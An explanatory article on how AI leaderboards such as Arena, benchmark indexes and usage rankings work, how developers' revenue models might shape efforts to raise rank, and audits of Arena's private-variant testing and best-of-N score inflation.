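# Leaderboard rank and real usefulness: how AI developers' revenue models affect what they optimize

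## What the rankings measure and how developers earn their money

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by score. The models on the best-known lists are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written requests (prompts). Several hundred now compete, far more than any buyer can try, so many buyers start from the top of a list and developers advertise a high place. A high place does not by itself show that a model is useful in practice, and some developers may have more reason than others to pursue one, possibly because of how they earn their money. A company may sell access to a proprietary model, which customers can use only through the developer's own or licensed services, or it may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run.

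Public rankings are based on people's votes between answers, scores on a fixed set of tasks, and how much traffic a model handles.

### Votes

Arena is the best-known ranking by votes. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts these sales at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. The basic procedure is still the one described in Arena's launch post. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer, either immediately or after further conversation. The site then reveals the models' names. Each comparison is called a battle. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

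Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use and that have received at least 1,000 votes. Developers may also enter unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, in battles under an alias. Arena shares those results only with the developer.

To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every AI model one number, the Arena score, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

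P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 200 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A ranking's maker therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between artifacts that AI models build, uses the same formula and sets the average score at 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher scorer.

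The gaps at the top of Arena are far smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507, and the older Claude Opus 4.6, in one of its two listed settings, was thirteenth with 1,496. For this 11-point gap, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−11/400)), or about 0.516. The model eight places higher would therefore be expected to win about 51.6% of battles between the two, compared with 50% if their ratings were equal.

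A 50-point gap gives the higher-ranked model a 57% win rate. That is roughly the gap between first place and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 1,476. At 100 points the win rate reaches 64%, so the lower-ranked model still wins more than one battle in three. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a vote-based ranking of image and video generators, also calculates the 64% figure from the formula.

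A table in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives a lower expected win rate for a 100-point gap, 56%, because it uses e (about 2.718) as the base of the exponent, where Arena's scale uses 10. Arena's launch post and a copy of its early rating code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, both specify base 10.

Gaps this small could be due to chance. Arena publishes a confidence interval around each score and derives a "rank spread" from these intervals. The best rank a model could hold is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above its lowest. If two spreads overlap, Arena regards the models as tied, although the leaderboard still lists them in separate places.

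The Bradley–Terry method also assumes that a model stays the same from one battle to the next. Arena began with chess's Elo system, which updates ratings after each game and counts recent games more heavily, an approach that suits players who improve. Models with fixed weights don't improve between battles, and Arena has the full record of votes, so at the end of 2023 it switched to fitting all battles together regardless of their order. Arena conceded when it announced the change that the assumption is weaker for proprietary models, which developers can alter without notice. It began to list dated versions separately. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of votes between the two. The voters or their prompts might have changed between the two periods, but the March version still did well when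 Arena brought it back and gathered 1,000 new votes.

A vote records what one person prefers at the moment of reading. The voter may not know the right answer, and seldom suffers the consequences of a wrong one. Visitors choose their own prompts, and when Arena sorted 50,000 of them by topic in 2023, they ranged from role-playing and story writing to programming advice. Arena now heads its text ranking with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", which is much narrower than asking which model is best overall. It runs separate rankings for search, web development and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

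### Static benchmarks and indexes

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the most cited, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The advantage of static benchmarks over voting is that each question has a right answer and every model gets the same questions. Their main weakness, which also comes from using fixed questions, is contamination. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the text developers use to train their models, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) surveys contamination alongside other defects: tests become too easy to separate good models from each other, whoever compiles a leaderboard chooses which tests count, and a single average can hide a serious weakness. One remedy for contamination is a held-out test, whose questions were secret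 or did not exist when the developer trained the model.

Any one benchmark is narrow, so testing companies combine several into an index. A prominent example is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The tests are much more involved than multiple-choice questions. AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks in simulated office software, such as email and customer databases. A program checks the final state of the software, and a task scores zero if the model has broken something it was supposed to leave alone. In AA-Briefcase, models work through pieces of a multi-week business project with thousands of source files and hand in finished documents, which other AI models grade.

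Even so, the weights are a matter of judgement. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall with 3,000 questions, accuracy contributes 10% of the index and avoiding invented answers contributes 5%. A hospital or a law firm might well reverse those weights. The total also hides how much a model's scores vary between kinds of work. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, at 26.0 overall, which is the average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model to draft business documents would judge it quite differently from someone choosing one for laboratory calculations, but both see the same overall score in the ranking.

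Realistic tasks still leave out parts of real work. A model doing an AA-Briefcase task has no internet connection, cannot ask the client to clarify, and starts each task without its earlier submissions. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not apply to every use but maintains that it is the most useful summary available. It has also built indexes for particular professions, which weight each ability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. For finance and accounting, its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives 30% of the weight to multi-step work with tools and 25% to business knowledge. This brings the score closer to what an accountant needs, but it still measures performance on tests.

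### Usage

A usage ranking orders models by how much people use them, usually measured in tokens, the words or fragments of words that models read and write. The most visible list comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter counts each model's prompt and answer tokens daily, leaving out requests that customers keep private.

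Usage is a valuable measure because it reflects choices people made for their own purposes, often with their own money. It is also harder to fake cheaply than a vote. But the list covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it misses everyone who uses the ChatGPT app, buys directly from a developer or runs an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenRouter cautions that its figures measure neither users nor spending, and that some models are wordier than others. A model that uses 2,000 tokens for an answer another model gives in 500 is counted as having four times the usage. Price also affects the ranking. In late October 2026 a low-priced DeepSeek model headed the monthly list, and one of the top ten was free.

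### Deployed value

Most buyers want to know a model's deployed value, the benefit users get from it in real work. This can be thought of as what the finished job is worth, minus the price of the model and the time people spend checking and fixing its output. Errors that nobody catches also reduce the total, sometimes months later.

Suppose an accountant gives two models a year of invoices to reconcile. The first returns a polished summary with one invented total, and the second returns a plain but correct table. A voter with no stake in the invoices could easily prefer the first. If the accountant notices the invented total and keeps asking the first model to try again, each failed attempt adds to its token count. In this case both the vote and the usage figure favour the worse model.

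Because prices differ, a higher-ranked model can be worse value than a lower-ranked one even when no one makes a mistake. On Arena's November list, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,502 at a median cost of $0.46 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,498 at about $0.01. Under the formula, that four-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%. The more expensive model would be a poor purchase for everyday chat. It might be a bargain for a hard engineering problem, but few Arena visitors bring problems that would reveal this. A model's value in use depends on who is using it and for what, and no leaderboard reports it directly. Most of that value arises inside companies that do not publish the results.

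Developers and buyers therefore rely on the measures they can see. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to track once people aim at it. How hard a developer works to raise its rank may depend on how much a high rank is worth to it.

### Open weights and who pays

People who describe AI companies as "open" or "closed" often conflate whether anyone can download a model's weights with who funds the developer's work. The two can vary separately, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has shown within a single year.

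Meta released its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in 2025, with open weights. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model and offered outside developers only a private preview for selected partners, an arrangement Fortune (2026) judged more proprietary than rivals' paid models. In July Meta began selling access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its first paid API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model). It charged $4.25 per million tokens of output, a price The Decoder described as well below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta returned to open releases in August, when it gave away Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Fortune (2026) noted that it also planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open followed in October,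 and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model to date (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*).

Advertising brought in $50.08 billion of Meta's $51.24 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or about 98%, according to PPC Land. A few months of API sales are unlikely to have changed that share much, since Meta (2026) expects total revenue of $61–64 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

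Four revenue models cover most developers.

The first is selling access to proprietary models, through subscriptions or an API. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main examples. The Decoder says both depend on high margins and face competition from both large conglomerates and cheap Chinese models. On Arena's November list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a blended input and output price of $40 per million tokens.

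Other developers release a model's weights and sell hosted access to the same model. They can still charge for access because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Willison (2026) counts 1.7 trillion parameters in DeepSeek V4 Pro, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most people who want to use it will pay DeepSeek or another host to run it. A permissive licence lets rival hosts offer the identical model, which holds prices down. For example, Arena lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the permissive MIT licence, at $0.21 per million tokens. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, also releases weights and sells hosted access.

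A third group of developers releases model weights and funds their development from another business. Meta has advertising, while Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has online retail and a cloud-computing business that can also earn money from hosting the models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* counts advertising income as a structural advantage for Meta and Google over companies that depend on API margins and subscriptions, since it can cover the costs of training and running models.

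Finally, some developers rely on grants, donations or public money. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the weights, training data and code for its Olmo models. It doesn't need to earn back the cost of a model from the people who use it.

| Developer | Weights | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proprietary main models; open gpt-oss models | Subscriptions and API sales |
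| Anthropic | Proprietary | Subscriptions and API sales |
| Meta | Both | Advertising; some API sales since July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Many open Qwen models; some proprietary | Retail and cloud computing |
| DeepSeek | Open | API sales; backing from its founder's hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Open Kimi models | Subscriptions, API sales and investors |
| Mistral | Both | Business customers and investors |
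| Allen Institute for AI | Open | Donations and grants |

The right-hand column is less precise than the middle one because anyone can check whether a model's weights are available, but private companies disclose little about how much of their costs their customers cover. DeepSeek could fit under hosted access or under another business's funding, depending on how much its parent still contributes. Investment also makes companies harder to classify, because a young company can spend investors' money for years before its sales pay for anything.

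Half the developers in the table release the weights of some models and withhold those of others, as does Google, with its open-weight Gemma and proprietary Gemini. The withheld model is usually the stronger one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 1,317 in an Arena listing where the leading proprietary models scored above 1,500. Alibaba has kept larger versions such as Qwen3-Max to its own services, and Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3 while publishing its Small models. Because these firms would count as both "open" and "proprietary", it makes more sense to compare individual models and then ask who paid for each.

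## What economic theory predicts about who chases rankings

A company choosing an AI model by its rank is like an employer choosing job applicants by their education, because neither can see in advance how good the work will be. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s. Their models explain why a developer might put effort into raising its rank in ways that do little for its users, but their predictions conflict about which developers have the most reason to do so. The answer depends on how much a high rank is worth to each developer, and developers don't publish that.

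### Rank as a signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used "signal" for a visible characteristic that a person can change at some cost, such as education. Age is not a signal, because a person can't change it. A leaderboard rank is a signal in this sense because a developer can spend money to raise it.

Spence's main example has two groups of applicants, with productivities of 1 and 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. Education does not make anyone more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. For any requirement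 between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and employers are right to believe that educated applicants are worth more.

This works only because education is cheaper for the more productive group. If a diploma costs everyone 0.4, and employers pay 1.5 to people who have one and 1 to people who don't, everybody gets a diploma. Employers learn nothing from it, but an applicant without one would be 0.1 worse off. Leaderboards could end up in the same state if raising an Arena score by 50 points costs the same for developers of weak and strong models. A high score would then be just a cost of entering the market.

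Even an informative signal can be wasteful. If the two groups are equally large and employers have no signal, they pay everyone the average productivity, 1.5. With the education requirement, the less productive group gets 1 and the more productive group keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its education, so both groups are worse off.

Unlike in this example, much of the work that raises an AI model's rank also makes it more useful. Spence also assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. But the leading AI developers are few and release new models several times a year, so people may ignore a company's next high rank if its high-ranking models keep disappointing them. This threat is stronger for a company that could lose paying customers.

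### Effort goes where the reward is

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

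In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the result depends on whether the tasks compete for the teacher's time and attention. If they do, a larger reward for test scores draws effort away from untested teaching, which suffers. If they don't, rewarding one task doesn't affect the other. Training a model on a benchmark's questions closely resembles a case they mention, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 passing students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

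An employer can limit the damage by weakening the incentive. In another of their examples, a homeowner cares a lot about the quality of building work but can only measure whether it finishes on time. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would draw the builder's attention away from quality. This remedy isn't available for AI rankings because developers have no single employer. Investors, journalists and buyers each decide how much weight to give a top place.

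Holmstrom and Milgrom use ownership to explain why fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it. A manager with the same stake in this month's sales, but none in the restaurant's future, might let the place run down. A developer that sells access to its models is more like the franchisee, since it loses future income when a model disappoints its users. A developer that gets its money elsewhere has less income to lose when users are disappointed.

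### A worked example

A small model with made-up numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a developer chooses an amount of useful effort, u, which makes its model better for users and also raises its rank, and an amount of ranking-only effort, r, which raises its rank and does nothing else. Tuning a model to the answer format of one benchmark would be ranking-only effort. Each unit of ranking gain is worth s to the developer, and each unit of usefulness also brings in revenue of p. The developer maximizes

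s(u + r) + pu − ½(u² + r²)

The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster as effort increases. An extra unit of ranking-only effort brings in s and costs r, so the developer stops at r = s. An extra unit of useful effort brings in s + p, so u = s + p. The share of all effort that goes into rank alone is therefore

r / (u + r) = s / (2s + p)

Suppose two developers value rank equally, with s = 1. The first sells access to its model and has p = 4, so its ranking-only share is 1/6, or about 17%. The second earns little from the use of its model and has p = 0.5, so its share is 1/2.5, or 40%. On these assumptions, the developer that earns less from use puts a larger share of its effort into chasing rankings.

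Both developers, however, do the same amount of ranking-only work, one unit. It is a smaller share of the seller's work because the seller does 5 units of useful work and the other developer does 1.5. If a model's score is u + r, both scores exceed the model's usefulness by one unit, so measuring score inflation would show no difference between the two companies.

Rank is also probably not worth the same to both companies. A company with a sales team and an established product can use first place to win new contracts, while a company with nothing to sell cannot. If the value of rank rises in proportion to revenue from usefulness, say s = p/4, the share of ranking-only work is 17% for every developer and the predicted difference disappears. The seller does eight times as much ranking-only work as the other company, but also eight times as much useful work. In this model the share depends only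 on the ratio of s to p, so a company's revenue from its models isn't enough to predict it.

So far the two kinds of effort have had separate costs. In a real company they compete for the same engineers and computing power, as the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's hours. Adding 0.2ur to the cost accounts for this, because it raises the cost of each kind of effort as the other increases. With s = 1 for both companies, the seller now does no ranking-only work, while the other developer still puts 35% of its effort into it. Competition for resources therefore strengthens the argument that sales revenue discourages ranking-only work, provided that rank is worth the same to every developer.

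Useful effort can even fall as rank becomes more valuable, if it does little to raise rank. If useful work raises rank only a tenth as much as ranking-only work does, the low-revenue developer's useful effort falls from about 0.42 to 0.31 when s doubles from 1 to 2. Critics of test-based pay expected this harm in schools. The result suggests that a ranking's design may matter as much as a developer's source of income.

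### Three rival predictions

**Developers without sales chase rank more.** A new company with no customers has to attract investors, staff and people willing to build on its models, and a public ranking is one of the few things it can show them. This corresponds to a high s and a low p. But established companies advertise their ranks too. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement by Alibaba's cloud business that its Qwen2.5-Max model had secured top rankings in Chatbot Arena.

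A useful AI model can also benefit its owner when sales are low. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated an economic model of why companies open their AI models. In it, owners first choose how open to be with their training data, code, documentation and weights. Outside developers then choose which AI model to build on, based on its quality, openness and running cost. The owner learns from what they build and uses it to improve the next generation of models, which attracts more developers.

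Using data from Hugging Face and model documentation, Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that companies are counting on later adoption to make up the difference. They infer this future value rather than observe it, by assuming that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness and that later benefits must therefore cover the remaining costs. They describe the estimates as preliminary.

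If Jamison and Yu are right, an open-weight developer with no sales still has good reason to make its models useful, since outside developers will only keep building on models that work. The value of p should then include expected future adoption. Rank may also become more valuable, because people have to notice a model before they adopt it. Jamison and Yu's economic model doesn't include leaderboards, so it can't show which effect is larger.

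Theory predicts that companies that sell access put more effort into rank, because a first place is worth most to them. They also put a larger share of their effort into rank if charging for access raises the payoff from rank (s) faster than the payoff from usefulness (p). Companies that release their weights and also sell hosted access fall between these sellers and companies that only release weights. If rival hosts offer the same model and take half the business, the developer earns half as much from both rank and usefulness, so the ratio of s to p and the predicted share of effort stay the same.

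**Open weights discourage ranking-only work.** Anyone can download the exact version of an open-weight model that earned the score and test it on new questions. Outsiders can test proprietary models only through a service that the developer controls and can alter. If ranking-only work is more likely to embarrass open-weight developers, they have a reason to do less of it, whoever funds them.

Open weights don't reveal what a model was trained on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the extent of training on benchmark questions is hard to verify because the training data of leading closed models is proprietary. Many open-weight developers also keep their training data private. Outsiders can test an open-weight model on new questions, but they can search its training data for existing benchmark questions only if the developer has released that data, as the Allen Institute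 has for its Olmo models.

The table applies each prediction to the original model, with separate costs. Each cell gives the ranking-only share of effort, with the amount of ranking-only effort in brackets. The third row adds a penalty of 0.5 per unit of ranking-only effort for the open-weight developer, to represent expected embarrassment.

| Assumption | Seller (p = 4) | Developer with few sales (p = 0.5) |
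|---|---|---|
| Rank is worth 1 to both | 17% (1) | 40% (1) |
| Rank is worth a quarter of p | 17% (1) | 17% (0.125) |
| Rank is worth 1 to both, but the developer with few sales has open weights | 17% (1) | 25% (0.5) |
| Rank is worth 2 to the seller and 0.125 to the other | 25% (2) | 17% (0.125) |

Any of these patterns could be correct, but checking directly would require a record of what developers' staff did. Researchers sometimes have such records. For example, *Performance Manipulation* (2026) used about 1,500 publicly shared scripts from 28 machine-learning contests to separate contestants' "creative" effort from their "mechanistic" effort. Commercial AI developers publish nothing comparable, so outsiders have to infer ranking-only effort from a gap between a model's rank and its performance elsewhere.

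A gap between open-weight and proprietary models might come from a difference in quality rather than in incentives. Jamison and Yu cite empirical work by Habibi (2025) suggesting that companies have less incentive to release a model's weights as its quality approaches the best available. That would fit the habit of keeping the strongest models for paid services.

### Competing for the next place up

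The worked example treats every extra point of score as equally valuable. On a real leaderboard, a single point may move a model from second place to first, while another ten change nothing. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, built a game around this feature. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality, which the leaderboard's operator can't see, and chooses how much benchmark-specific training, e, to add. Its payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that training:

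payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

Chen and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. They prove that if one exists, the models must rank in order of quality, because a weaker model needs more training than a stronger one to reach the same high score. The developer in last place then gains nothing from benchmark training, so it stops. The developer above it can then stop too without losing its place, and so on up to the top. So in the only possible equilibrium, no developer does any benchmark-specific training.

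But this equilibrium holds only if no developer can profitably overtake the model just above it. If moving up one place is worth more than the training it requires, some developer will do it, and the game has no equilibrium of this kind. Developers continue to have reason to spend a little more to gain or defend a place. In this account, the problem with leaderboards is that they start a race that never settles, and the ranking at any moment may or may not reflect quality.

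In the game, every developer gets the same reward for a given rank. Differences between companies are easy to add, though, because Chen and colleagues show that multiplying a developer's costs by a constant has the same effect as rescaling its rewards. A company that earns ten times as much from each rank is in the same position as one that can train for a tenth of the cost. One such company ranked just below a close rival is enough to end the state in which nobody trains for the benchmark.

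The pressure to chase rankings also depends on how rewards vary with rank. If only first place is rewarded, the pressure is greatest near the top. If the first ten places are rewarded equally, it is greatest around tenth. If rewards fall gradually, it is weaker everywhere. Different types of developer could therefore compete for different positions on the same list, though this would not make any of them more honest. A seller of expensive access may need to be first overall, while an open-weight developer may only need to have the best open model, as Meta's description of Muse Spark Open suggests.

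Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training on the task before scoring it. Extra preparation by a developer then adds little. They tested this on five sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 model, using Winogrande, a benchmark of questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 additional steps.

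The second number is a rough estimate, because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the experiment covered, and all five models belong to one family. The theory also assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models and that scores contain no noise. Still, the contrast is so large that the basic point would hold even if the estimate were considerably off. The method is easiest to apply to open-weight models, because an evaluator can train them without permission, while the developer of a proprietary model would have to provide access to training.

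### What Arena's record shows

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) combined a theory of leaderboard competition with more than two years of Arena scores. They mainly asked whether a shared leaderboard pushes developers towards models that are good at the same things, an outcome they call monoculture.

In their contest, N developers each invest in several abilities, such as coding, mathematics and writing. Developer i's payoff is

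(1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(xᵢ)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's level of ability k, and wₖ is that ability's weight in the ranking. The function σ turns the gap between two developers' abilities into a chance of winning, as the Bradley–Terry formula does for Arena. The sums average this chance over all rivals and abilities, and c(xᵢ) is the cost of the developer's total investment. Each developer has its own "production function", which describes how well it turns investment into ability.

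Because the payoff is a win rate, a slightly better model earns only a slightly higher reward. The game therefore has an equilibrium as long as the returns on investment diminish fast enough. Raman and colleagues also consider a case with no equilibrium, in which a small advantage wins almost every comparison. Each developer then wants to leapfrog the other, much as in the game of Chen and colleagues. Whether competition settles down therefore depends partly on whether customers reward developers for their models' quality or for their rank.

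When developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. Differences between developers can lead them to specialize. In one example with two abilities, each developer is four times as effective as its rival at improving one ability and invests only in that one. But very different developers can also build similar models. In another example, a ranking gives one ability 65% of the weight, and two developers with quite different production functions both concentrate on it, so their models have nearly the same relative strengths.

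To see which pattern occurs in practice, Raman and colleagues collected Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They focused on eight prompt categories, including coding, math, creative writing and instruction following. For each developer's top model, they adjusted the ratings for the model's overall strength and each category's general level, leaving only its relative strengths and weaknesses. The average similarity between developers' profiles was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, hardly higher than the −0.051 produced by random shuffling.

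Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and math, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were both relatively strong in following instructions and handling longer requests. Raman and colleagues describe the clusters as cutting across developer types, and they didn't test for differences by revenue model. The two pairs do happen to earn money differently, since Google and Meta rely on advertising while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access.

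The other clusters make a link with revenue less likely. Amazon and NVIDIA also fund their models with income from other businesses, but their models were relatively strong in coding and weak in creative writing, the reverse of Google's and Meta's. A strength in conversation also wouldn't show that Google and Meta were trying to please Arena's voters, because both build assistants for the general public, who benefit from models that converse well.

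In the second test, Raman and colleagues examined whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model, and compared the old model's gap to the best rival in each category with the improvement that followed. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

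Chance errors in scores can produce part of such a pattern. If an old model's score is too low by chance, both its gap and the next model's improvement look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 Arena battles at random into two halves, so any "catch-up" between the halves had to be noise. This false effect was about 0.10, much too small to account for the result.

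It is harder to tell whether developers were chasing the leader. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from the strength of its best rival, they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model. Improvement followed mainly from the developer's own weakness. A company whose last model was unusually poor at math would probably improve at math in its next model even if Arena didn't exist.

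Arena's field has also become much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. According to the theory of Chen and colleagues, this should make work that improves only a model's rank more tempting for every kind of developer, because overtaking a close rival takes little effort while the reward for a higher place may be as large as before.

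Raman and colleagues then compared the ratings with usage on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of observed tokens. This should be a cautious estimate, because they could match only 213 of OpenRouter's 408 models to Arena, covering 71.3% of tokens, and counted the rest as outside the 150-point range. However, the result is weak evidence that rank drives usage. A 150-point gap implies that the leader wins about 70% of battles, so the range includes models that voters find clearly worse. Usage also spread out over the period. The "effective number" of developers, which gives more weight to those with larger token shares, rose 2.7-fold.

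Raman and colleagues say these findings don't show that leaderboards caused the convergence. Competition and model development change together, and developers could also have converged by reading the same research or hiring each other's staff. Some of OpenRouter's traffic goes through automatic routing, where software picks the model. The data also can't separate useful effort from effort that only improves rank, because both raise an Arena score. A developer that closed a 50-point gap in coding by improving the code its model writes would look the same as one that closed it by learning what voters prefer.

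## Audits of the Arena leaderboard

Raman and colleagues worked from published scores, which can't show whether a developer entered one version of a model on Arena or tried twenty and kept the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues looked for the versions that never reached the public list. They reported that a few large companies were testing many private variants before choosing one to release, and that Arena gave these companies more data than it gave anyone else.

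Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most came from datasets Arena had released. Arena leaves private variants out of those datasets, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

The lead authors work for Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and competes on the leaderboard. The other authors come from six universities and research institutes, including the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on Arena. The study came about because Cohere noticed in late 2024 that its open-weight Aya Expanse model was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models. Cohere asked Arena why and learned in the discussions that some developers were testing several variants privately. Singh and colleagues disclose these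 affiliations and the study's origin. Arena disputed many of their claims one by one, and they revised the study in May 2025, so readers can check most of the claims against Arena's reply.

### Private variants

Singh and colleagues identified the variants by asking the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a variant to a company if it named that company consistently. Models sometimes answer incorrectly, so the counts are approximate. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers found 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The startup Reka had one variant and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, which it had entered as an experiment.

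Singh and colleagues described this as an unstated policy that favored selected companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test. It argued that large companies submit more models because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, including models that interpret images. This was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, which implies roughly three to five each.

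Both sides have a point about the rules. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, had published an evaluation policy. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. A developer reading the earlier policy could easily have missed that this was allowed. That might explain why academic labs ran no private tests, although they also have fewer variants to try.

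In its first public response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this skips the most interesting part of the complaint, which is that a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. Willison wanted a note beside each leading score with the number of variants the developer had tried and the scores of the others.

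### How picking the best variant raises a score

Best-of-N selection means testing N variants and publishing only the one that scored highest. It raises the published score for two reasons: the top scorer is probably a variant that voters really do prefer, and it has probably also been lucky, because each score is based on a limited number of votes.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants. Their true Arena scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, and the chance error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

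√(15² + 10²) ≈ 18

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 lies on average about two standard deviations, or 36 points, above the mean. Real differences between variants account for 69% of the variance (15²/(15² + 10²)), so about 25 of those points are real and 11 are luck. If new voters judged the winning variant, its expected lead over the average variant would fall to about 25 points.

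The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Halving the error takes about four times as many votes.

| Variants tested | Error in each score | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 10 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 27 | 5 | 32 | 28 | 3 |
| 27 identical copies | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

(Figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

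Only 31 points separated first place from thirteenth on Arena's November 2026 list, so 36 points is a large difference. A company with a slightly weaker family of models can therefore finish above a stronger rival that entered only one version, as Singh and colleagues also showed in a simulation.

### How large is the effect?

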